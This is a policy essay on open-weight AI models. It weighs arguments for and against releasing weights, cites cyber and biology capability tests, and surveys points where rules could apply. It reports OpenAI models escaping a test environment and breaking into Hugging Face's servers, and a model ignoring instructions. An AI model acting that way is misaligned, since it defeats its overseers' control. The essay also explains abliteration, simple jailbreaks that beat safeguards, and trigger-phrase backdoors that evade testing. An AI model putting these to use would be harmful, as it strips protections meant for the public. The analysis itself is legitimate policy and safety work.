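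The signatories mostly have in mind testing how a model behaves, which anyone with enough hardware can do with an open-weight model without the developer's permission. This is a real advantage, but the early free-software programmers meant more than this by openness.

The best example for the defence argument comes from July, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* recounts that when Hugging Face investigated, the closed models it tried refused to process the attackers' commands. Hugging Face finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, running on its own computers.

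Coin Center, an American group that defends cryptocurrency, compares safety rules that bind only defenders to the Clipper chip, which criminals and hostile states were never going to use voluntarily. It calls such rules "friendly fire".

The incident is good evidence that a closed model's refusals can hinder a defender at a critical moment, but it doesn't show that open weights are the only remedy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use the models that are best at attacking software. The comparison with Clipper also leaves out that encryption protects its user and can't break into anyone else's computer, whereas a model that can analyse an attack may be able to carry one out.

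### The dissident's laptop

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, who helps activists use AI, made the privacy argument in November 2026 in the *Journal of Democracy* article "Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom". He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest. Her questions stay on her laptop if she runs a model there, but if she asks ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read them, and a government could demand them or a spy could steal them.

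This is probably the strongest of the four arguments, because it works for the same reason as end-to-end encryption. It applies better to India and Thailand than to Iran, whose government has little power over American AI companies. But an Iranian dissident may have no bank card that those companies accept, which Gladstein also gives as a reason to use open models. Neither an open nor a closed model helps much if the police seize the laptop with her plans on it.

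The main difficulty is hardware. Gladstein concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone can't do what activists need. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The dissident would have to use a much weaker model or rent somebody else's computers.

Gladstein also writes that "no one can stop you from downloading" a model from a site like Hugging Face. This is the impossibility claim, and it is too strong. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, though people there can get many of the same models elsewhere. Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, as Gladstein reports, so a single American company now owns the movement's main distribution site. He adds that after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and before he returned, people in the industry feared that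 American support for open weights would dwindle. That fear suggests the movement relies too heavily on one person for one that aims to disperse power.

Supporters' slogan for the dispersal claim, according to the podcast Interconnects, is "not your weights, not your mind", adapted from the Bitcoin slogan "not your keys, not your coins". Most Bitcoin owners ignored that advice to hold their own keys, and most people may likewise choose a company's AI service because it is easier.

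### A more modest claim than in 1988

Tim May expected cryptography to weaken governments permanently, whereas the signatories of the 2026 letter want the American government's help and promise to "extend American technological leadership" in return. They agree with May that nobody can take back a technology once it has spread. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they conclude only that a ban would be the wrong response, and they accept "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

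Other supporters also leave room for rules. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, opposes bans but wants AI companies to monitor their services for abuse and somebody to monitor the physical infrastructure. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for openness by default while managing the uncertain risks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues mainly that regulation should not penalise open models.

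Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, has moved furthest from the old argument while keeping its distrust of central power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that protect people better than they harm them and don't depend on a trusted authority. His examples include air filters, vaccines with published recipes and more secure software. He thinks the two aims belong together because decentralised societies do well when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he argues, either they live with a constant risk of catastrophe or someone offers to protect everybody and never gives up the power.

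He therefore criticises people who want to decentralise AI without caring about defence. He also takes seriously the objection that superintelligent AI might arrive within about five years, before anyone could build the defences. In that case he supports legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. If liability were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week, which would be a stronger point of control than most officials have proposed.

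Coin Center comes closest to the old view. It writes that "Bad conduct should be punished as conduct" and that governments or companies that control everyone's tools in advance are trying "hopelessly" to prevent it. Its position is still weaker than May's, because it expects courts to keep punishing people. It admits that open AI will help criminals as well as dissidents, but considers concentrated power more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates". That may be right about encryption and money, but it is much less obvious for a technology that might one day help a few people start a pandemic.

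Some supporters borrow from gun politics instead. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), an interview with the physicist who founded a movement for faster AI development, asks in its headline whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". Wanting such an amendment suggests a belief that governments might be able to control AI, since there would be little need for it otherwise.

### Ball's objection

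Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, stated the impossibility claim more boldly than most supporters. In a post on 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reproduced, he called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and said he suspected that their admirers liked them for that reason.

In the same post, Ball explained how the government could limit the use of open models anyway. Agencies could publish vague warnings, for instance that Chinese models may contain hidden backdoors, until "every regulated enterprise backs off". He expected the administration to try some version of this. It would work much as the export rules on browsers did, since hobbyists would keep their copies of the models while banks stopped using them. If Ball is right, the government could still deter people with much to lose from using open models.

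Ball's main objection was that investors have less reason to pay for the next model if anyone can get a good one free. He thought the state might end up providing AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism".

Stout replies, "A commodity is not communism", and points out that private companies paid for Linux and built profitable businesses on it. He also sees a contradiction in Ball's case. If customers will pay extra for the best models, he argues, free ones are no threat, and if they won't, the best models aren't worth their price.

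This argument is too simple because it ignores how long a developer has before a free rival catches up. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month until then. It breaks even if the rival takes six months and loses $1 billion if the rival takes four. Investors might therefore refuse to fund the next model even if customers would pay for the best one. Coin Center points out that the internet also needed huge investments, although its protocols stayed open. But the companies that laid the cables could charge for using them, while a developer that gives away its weights has to earn the money back from something else.

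Companies that earn their money from other products may well pay to develop open models. That would answer Ball's worry about investment, but the models' future would then depend on those companies, as happened with much free software.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic published a reply to the letter on 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, because the ban would cover legitimate businesses and criminals are unlikely to be among them. His proposals include mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

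Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models widen access and that nobody can withdraw released weights, but he disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants models tested before release because release is permanent, much as the Fifth Circuit reasoned about gun files. Coin Center concludes from the same permanence that prevention is hopeless.

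Amodei's position is less accommodating than it first appears, because requiring developers to pass a test before publishing amounts to banning any model that fails. He doesn't want to decide in advance which models would fail, but the answer matters a great deal to anyone planning to release one.

A concrete case came within weeks, when the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks of safety checks with selected security partners. In an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

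Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but NIST had also assessed GLM-5.3 as highly capable at cyberattacks. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced 50 working attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. So the claim about the model's ability seems sound. But Blanco also reports that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert used this point against calls for a ban.

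A month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Still, officials also confidently predicted disaster from encryption and amateur biology, and supporters of open weights are entitled to ask for evidence.

### Waiting for the first disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander worries about AI risk but doesn't want a ban on open weights yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that governments are reluctant to pay to prevent a disaster and overreact once a small one has happened. He concludes that campaigners should use their influence only on dangers that would give no warning. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, because such an AI would hide its plans until it was ready. He expects criminals with open models to do visible damage first, and governments to ban open weights soon after.

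He applies this even to biological attacks, arguing that most past attackers killed nobody and that AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He also counts the Las Vegas house as bioterrorism that the police stopped in time, although the FBI found no danger to the community there.

Alexander acknowledges the best counterargument, that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that none might happen while effectiveness grows from twofold to a thousandfold. That growth takes about nine doublings, or three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. If attackers try something once every two years on average, the chance of no attempt in that time is about 22%. If effectiveness doubles every two months, the chance is about 47%. Alexander expects better AI to encourage more attempts, which would make an early warning more likely.

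A ban that followed the warning would also leave the released models in circulation, but it could still stop developers from publishing stronger ones. Waiting is therefore reasonable if the models already out can do only limited damage. Alexander is willing to take that risk because without open weights, people might depend entirely on a few companies. He would be shocked, though, if open models never caused even a small disaster.

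### Who makes money from each answer

| Company | How it makes money from AI | Position on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model | Original signatory |
| Microsoft | Rents out computers that can run open or closed models | Original signatory |
| Amazon | Rents out computers, and is Anthropic's largest investor | Signed later |
| Google | Sells closed models and cloud computing, and releases some open models | Signed later |
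| OpenAI | Sells closed models and releases some open ones | Signed later |
| Anthropic | Sells closed models | Did not sign |

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's business model helps predict its view. Every new model can create demand for Nvidia's chips, whoever owns the model. Restrictions on open models would spare companies like Anthropic and OpenAI some cheap competition, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Moonshot, which is short of chips, also benefits from publishing Kimi K3's weights, because other companies can then run the model for customers Moonshot couldn't serve itself.

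OpenAI and Google fit the pattern less well. They joined the letter in the weekend after its release, about a week after Ball's post, which left Anthropic "alone in defending the business model all three companies still depend on", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model, and both companies still keep their best ones closed. When OpenAI did release some weights, it promised in *Open weights and AI for all* that AI would be "not concentrated in the hands of the few", and also hoped that other countries would build on "US-led rails".

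PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* describes Amodei's reply as a response to critics who accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. The Next Web noted that when the government restricted Anthropic's own models in June, the company objected that other models offered the same capability. The letter's signatories made much the same argument about open weights a month later. Anthropic could answer that the June order singled out its models, while the tests it wants would apply to everyone.

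Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate. This self-interest is a reason to check the arguments rather than dismiss them, and to give extra weight to what each side admits against its own interest. Nvidia, which profits when models spread, signed a letter conceding that nobody can take back released weights. Anthropic, which sells closed models, conceded in its report on GLM-5.3 that an open rival's ability to attack software can also help defenders.

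## How model weights compare with code, guns and biology tools

Nobody could recall PGP or the Liberator's files once enough people had saved them, and the same is true of a model's weights, which are also a file that people can copy. But a model differs from anything the earlier activists gave away because it is harder to understand than source code, is much more expensive to run, and can do some of its user's work.

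### Copies and safeguards

Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes and would take about 31 hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. Few people will keep a file that size if they can't run it, so a model probably has fewer holders than a popular gun design. But the authorities would have to reach each holder separately, and they would fail if even a few hundred companies, laboratories and hobbyists in different countries had copies.

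A developer that publishes a model also gives up controls that PGP never had. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can look for signs of abuse, ban users, and repair safeguards that users have bypassed. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers lose these options permanently when they release the weights.

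A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but users can undo this training. In one method, called abliteration, the user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers. The average difference is a pattern that roughly corresponds to refusing. The user then edits the weights so the model can no longer produce that pattern, and most of its other abilities survive. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, put the cost of dismantling a model's safeguards at less than $200.

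Some users won't need to do that. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack without stating a bad purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

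Models go out of date much faster than guns. A pistol design from 2013 works as well as it ever did, but people who use open models tend to switch whenever a better one appears. If developers stopped publishing new models, the copies in circulation would soon fall behind. But they would keep the abilities they had, and an old model stays dangerous as long as people run the software it can attack.

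### Testing a model that nobody can read

Anyone can open a file of weights, but they would learn almost nothing from reading it, because a single parameter has no meaning by itself. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and reading one per second would take about 10,000 years.

Because the code was open source, a reader who found the missing check behind Heartbleed could point to the line where it belonged. By contrast, when a model overuses the word "delve", an example from Nobel and colleagues, outsiders may guess that it picked up the habit from formal Nigerian English, but they can't confirm this without the training data.

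Testing works much better when the testers have the weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on servers it controlled, so Z.ai could not give the testers a better-behaved version than everyone else's. UK AISI and CAISI first tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of their tests.

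Private firms can test open models too. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This is good evidence for the mild version of the inspection argument, that more testers find more problems.

Tests show only how a model behaves on the inputs testers try. A developer could train a model to behave well until it reads a particular phrase, and testers who never typed that phrase would not find out. The xz backdoor was also well hidden, but once Andres Freund noticed slow logins, he could trace them to the program responsible. Researchers have no equally dependable way to trace a model's behaviour to its cause.

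Outsiders also can't repair a model the way they can repair a program. A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux submits a few changed lines, which the maintainers can read before accepting them. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight models have no equivalent, because nobody can tell from a set of altered weights what else the change will do. A user can retrain a private copy to behave better, but the original developer can't easily combine many users' improvements into the next version.

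### Adapting without rebuilding

The right to fork protected Redis users because Valkey's programmers could take the code and continue developing it. Nobel and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody could do this with Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Users could fine-tune it by training it a little more on their own examples, but they would need the original data to change its basic design or train a successor from the start. The researchers compared a model to a cake, which nobody can take apart to find its exact ingredients, and said Meta therefore had "a monopoly on the terms and conditions of Llama's successor models".

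Their complaints about Llama's licence don't apply to the leading open models of 2026. That licence listed forbidden uses and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which has no such conditions, and Kimi K3 has a modified version of the MIT licence, according to Forkast.

Nobel and colleagues also seem to have underestimated how much a developer can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text, then improve it in a second stage called post-training, often by setting it problems and rewarding successful attempts. Blanco quotes Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new model was more than twice as good as the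 old one at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). In principle, another company could have taken the GLM-5.2 weights and tried to do the same.

But Z.ai was improving its own model with its own engineers, computers and training problems, so this doesn't show that an outsider could have matched it, let alone a hobbyist. The 2024 conclusion still mostly holds, though for a somewhat different reason. Outsiders can't rebuild the base model because they lack the data, and the cost of post-training limits how far most of them can improve it.

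Developers may also be able to copy a model without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment, and nobody has proved that the distillation took place. If the researchers are right, open models may be catching up partly by learning from closed ones, which would make it harder for them to take the lead.

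Many users don't mind that they can't rebuild a model. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own machines. Purists wanted the data and training code so that they could reproduce a model. Pragmatists were happy with weights they could use, because they valued privacy and knowing that no company could change or withdraw the model they relied on. Open weights give users that kind of independence but don't let them decide what the next model will be like.

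### Who can run one

Anyone with a laptop could run PGP, and a 3D printer costs a few hundred dollars. The leading open models need much more powerful hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per parameter, a model with 320 billion parameters would fill more than two of them, and Kimi K3's weights would need ten.

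A server with eight such chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A bank, a university or a well-funded criminal group can afford that, but very few individuals can. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $10,000. That is enough memory to hold a model of GLM-5.3's reported size, but the computer would run it much more slowly than the server.

Renting is far cheaper than buying. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. AISI compared what a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens would cost at the developers' advertised prices.

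| Model | Weights | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 |

At these prices almost anybody can afford to use a strong open model on somebody else's hardware. Large companies have emerged to meet this demand. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

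Bitcoin's users went back to exchanges because managing their own keys was a nuisance. Users of the largest open models have a stronger reason to rely on a company, since most of them couldn't run the model at home. But unlike ChatGPT's users, they can choose which company hosts the model. If one host raises its prices or bans a customer, another can offer the same model.

### Advice for beginners in the laboratory

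Cheap DNA achieved less than its enthusiasts hoped because amateurs lacked tacit knowledge. A model might supply some of that knowledge by answering a beginner's questions at each step, as an experienced colleague would.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their filters for dangerous biology questions turned off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

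The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the final product. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble a piece of DNA and produce the virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included useless ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
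|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The trial showed no clear effect of AI on whether people finished the whole sequence, but with just nine finishers, it could have detected only a very large one. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

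Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI grew their cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

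The participants' experiences help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what to do with your hands. By the end, people with AI thought it had helped them less than they did in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

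This is a much better test than asking a model exam questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, gave beginners written questions and programming tasks, which can't show whether someone can keep cells alive. But the models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old by late 2026, and newer models less often make the kind of mistakes that held people back. The trial is therefore good evidence that access to AI in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence about what a beginner could do with the open models of 2027.

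### When the model does the work

In laboratory work, a model can only advise the person doing it, but a model can carry out a cyberattack itself. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called The Last Ones. Getting from a first foothold to full control of the network takes a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack without human help in one of ten attempts.

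The Last Ones is easier than a real target because the testers give the model its first foothold and deliberately leave a route through the network, and no staff are watching for intruders. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on a wider range of attacks. The model completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

A more realistic test used Firefox, the web browser. Its developer, Mozilla, publishes the source code of a security fix before most users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old and new code, find the flaw, and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take an expert. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 was given about $1,000 worth of computing and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Users could have lost files and saved passwords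 just by opening a web page.

Thousands of people had access to DIY biology tools, but few could do anything difficult with them. Anyone who can run a model capable of hacking also gets much of the skill, though the model can't fully take over choosing a target and avoiding being caught.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Because the best models are closed, defenders can use new abilities before attackers can download them. AISI estimated how long this lasts by matching each open model with a closed one that performed about as well and comparing their release dates.

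AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually needed an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones. CAISI separately tested GLM-5.2 that month. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave a newer estimate from the research institute Epoch AI in *The Epoch Brief*.

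| Tester | Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Tests in all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
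| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Index of cybersecurity tests | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed to 4 to 7 months in about a year.

The gap probably hadn't widened again, although Epoch's figure makes it look that way. Epoch counted back from October to the closed models that GLM-5.3 matched, which came out in March and April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so by AISI's method the gap would be about four or five months. Both methods are reasonable. AISI's measures how quickly open developers catch up, while Epoch's measures how far behind the best downloadable model is on a given day.

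All of these figures are rough. AISI had few simulated networks to test on, and it couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Some of Epoch's scores rest on only a few tests.

The difference in ability can also be large, even if the estimate of a few months is right. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. AISI warned in July that its results couldn't predict whether open models would soon match the leap closed models had made in April, and GLM-5.3 came close within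 weeks.

Nobel and colleagues thought it plausible that there would be no meaningful gap. So far there has been one, but it has become small enough that they may yet be right.

### A head start for defenders

The gap between closed and open models helps defenders only if they use it to make repairs. Suppose a new closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers can fix 100 a month. If an open model with the same ability appears after seven months, 300 flaws remain for attackers to find. If it appears after four months, 600 remain, twice as many.

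The real figures for 2026 are not encouraging. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, and they had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software by the time Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build similar attacks. That was a head start of less than five months. Two months after GLM-5.3's release, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic itself had reported to them. The Firefox experiment also shows that attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw before users have installed the fix.

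Closed models have continued to improve. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models, with their safeguards turned off, broke into a better-protected network in every completed run. Nobody had planted a route for them to find. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a model that can do this will be available to download in the first half of 2027.

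Defenders can also use open models, as Hugging Face did to investigate its July break-in. But an attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may take months to update its computers. Wide access helps defenders most when they can act on what they learn as quickly as attackers can.

### What changes for the liberation argument

Two of these differences strengthen the impossibility claim. First, anyone can strip out a released model's safeguards, so the developer's rules stop applying. Second, a model supplies skill. Gun laws in Europe and Japan held up partly because making a reliable gun at home is difficult, and amateur biology stayed fairly harmless partly because the work is hard. In hacking, open models are making lack of skill less of an obstacle.

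The same change weakens the needlessness claim. If lack of skill holds back fewer people, a society has to rely more on other ways of preventing harm. Users can test open weights, which helps, but they can't read them or distribute a fix that others can check. They are therefore less able to correct a model's faults than OpenSSL's volunteer maintainers were to correct its code.

The low price of using a model supports the dispersal claim, as does the freedom to change hosts and to keep a model that its developer would like to withdraw. The cost of training weakens the claim, because a few companies decide which models exist for everyone else to adapt. Expensive hardware also weakens the impossibility claim, because most people who use a leading open model depend on a company with a data centre, and there are far fewer data centres than laptops. This could change quickly if developers fit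 the same abilities into a model small enough to run at home.

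## Where rules can still apply to open-weight AI

Governments never removed PGP or the Liberator files from circulation. The rules that lasted applied to browser makers, cryptocurrency exchanges, sellers of gun kits and, most recently, companies that make DNA. Open-weight models also depend on companies and people that governments can regulate, both before the models are released and when someone runs them.

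| Point of control | What a rule there could do | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | Require tests, or delay or stop a release | Recall a model, or bind a developer in another country |
| Sites that host the file | Remove it from the place where most people look | Reach private copies and foreign sites |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Check customers and cut off abuse | Monitor people who own their servers |
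| Businesses and public buyers | Keep a model out of banks, ministries and power stations | Affect criminals |
| Physical inputs, such as synthetic DNA | Block a dangerous project, whichever model gave the advice | Block a cyberattack, which needs no special material |
| Liability for misuse | Punish people and compensate their victims | Reach attackers whom nobody can identify or arrest |

### Two weeks in August

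Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company wrote on the Hugging Face page that the model's skill at cyberattacks had "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. The model's score on one test of building attacks had risen from 24.4 to 54.4. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai planned to spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards, while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. It released the weights on 28 August.

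The two-week delay gave defenders a little more time to make repairs. Maintainers were patching the flaws listed on Anthropic's dashboard at a rate of about 100 a month, or about 50 in two weeks. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, the delay lengthened the defenders' head start by about a tenth.

Z.ai acknowledged that the delay couldn't give it any control over the model after release. By 6 September, Hugging Face had counted about 410,000 downloads of the model and listed 37 compressed versions. The count includes repeat and automated downloads, so the number of people with a copy is surely much smaller, but there are still far too many to track down. The two weeks of work also did not produce strong safeguards, since Anthropic's researchers got past them most of the time with simple techniques.

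A delay before release is more useful if outsiders can test the model during that time and extend the delay if they find a problem. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its release but couldn't have blocked it. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after the model became available to download. The model's developer, Z.ai, alone decided how long to wait before releasing it and what counted as safe enough.

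In an article for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen concluded that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. He found it more newsworthy that a company known for publishing quickly had waited at all.

### Hosts and data centres

An American court could order Hugging Face to remove a model and the modified versions users have uploaded there. This would probably deter people who are merely curious, but anyone who really wanted the model could get it from a site in another country.

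Large open-weight models are hard to run on a personal computer. The full GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.5 terabytes. (The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and an MIT licence.) Cornelißen lists compressed copies of the full model starting at 217 gigabytes, but the smallest perform noticeably worse. A 467-gigabyte copy would barely fit on Apple's 512-gigabyte computer. Most users will therefore rent computing power from a company, which could check who they are and watch for attacks.

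Z.ai's licence requires any company that sells access to AI models and has revenue of more than $10 billion over 12 months to pass a Z.ai security review before using the full GLM-5.3 commercially. Li Zixuan, who heads Z.ai, confirmed the rule to Chinese media. The rule covers large companies like Amazon and Microsoft but exempts smaller hosts, which an attacker could use instead. Licence terms are also hard to enforce across borders. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

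Stout argues that governments should regulate access to models rather than the weights, because the company that provides access can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. His own example shows how difficult this is. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to catch them because they were copying its product, but a company hosting someone else's free model has less reason to look for misuse.

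In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes building checks into the chips that run AI. With a technique called attestation, a chip produces a signed record of what it is running. Inspectors could then verify that a data centre was running approved work, and chips could limit the computing power available for anything else. He acknowledges the problems of chips already in use, risks to civil liberties, and the difficulty of doing this on a large scale. A signed record also can't show why someone is looking for a flaw in a hospital's software, since attackers and defenders may run the same model on the same code.

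### Buyers, materials and liability

The US government could ban Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure such as power stations. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions, including bans on government purchases, have the best chance of surviving in court.

Such a rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because contractors and power companies already face audits. It would protect them if a Chinese model turned out to contain a hidden backdoor, but not if an attacker used the same model against them, since the attacker has no federal contract to lose.

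Screening DNA orders protects against people whether they used an open model, a closed one or none, so it is a good measure whatever one thinks of open weights. Most American suppliers are still not legally required to do it, though. There is no equivalent for cyberattacks, so defenders have to fix the software instead.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful. Gomes points to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A company that removed a model's safeguards and sold the result might have to compensate people it injured. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Even when the directive applies, a victim has to connect the harm to a particular product, which is difficult if nobody knows which model the attacker used.

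### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose that the more dangerous a model might be, the more evidence of safety its developer should need before releasing the weights. They don't count the absence of a catastrophe so far as such evidence. Models that fell short of the requirement could still be available under restrictions, so that researchers and companies could use them without everyone having a copy.

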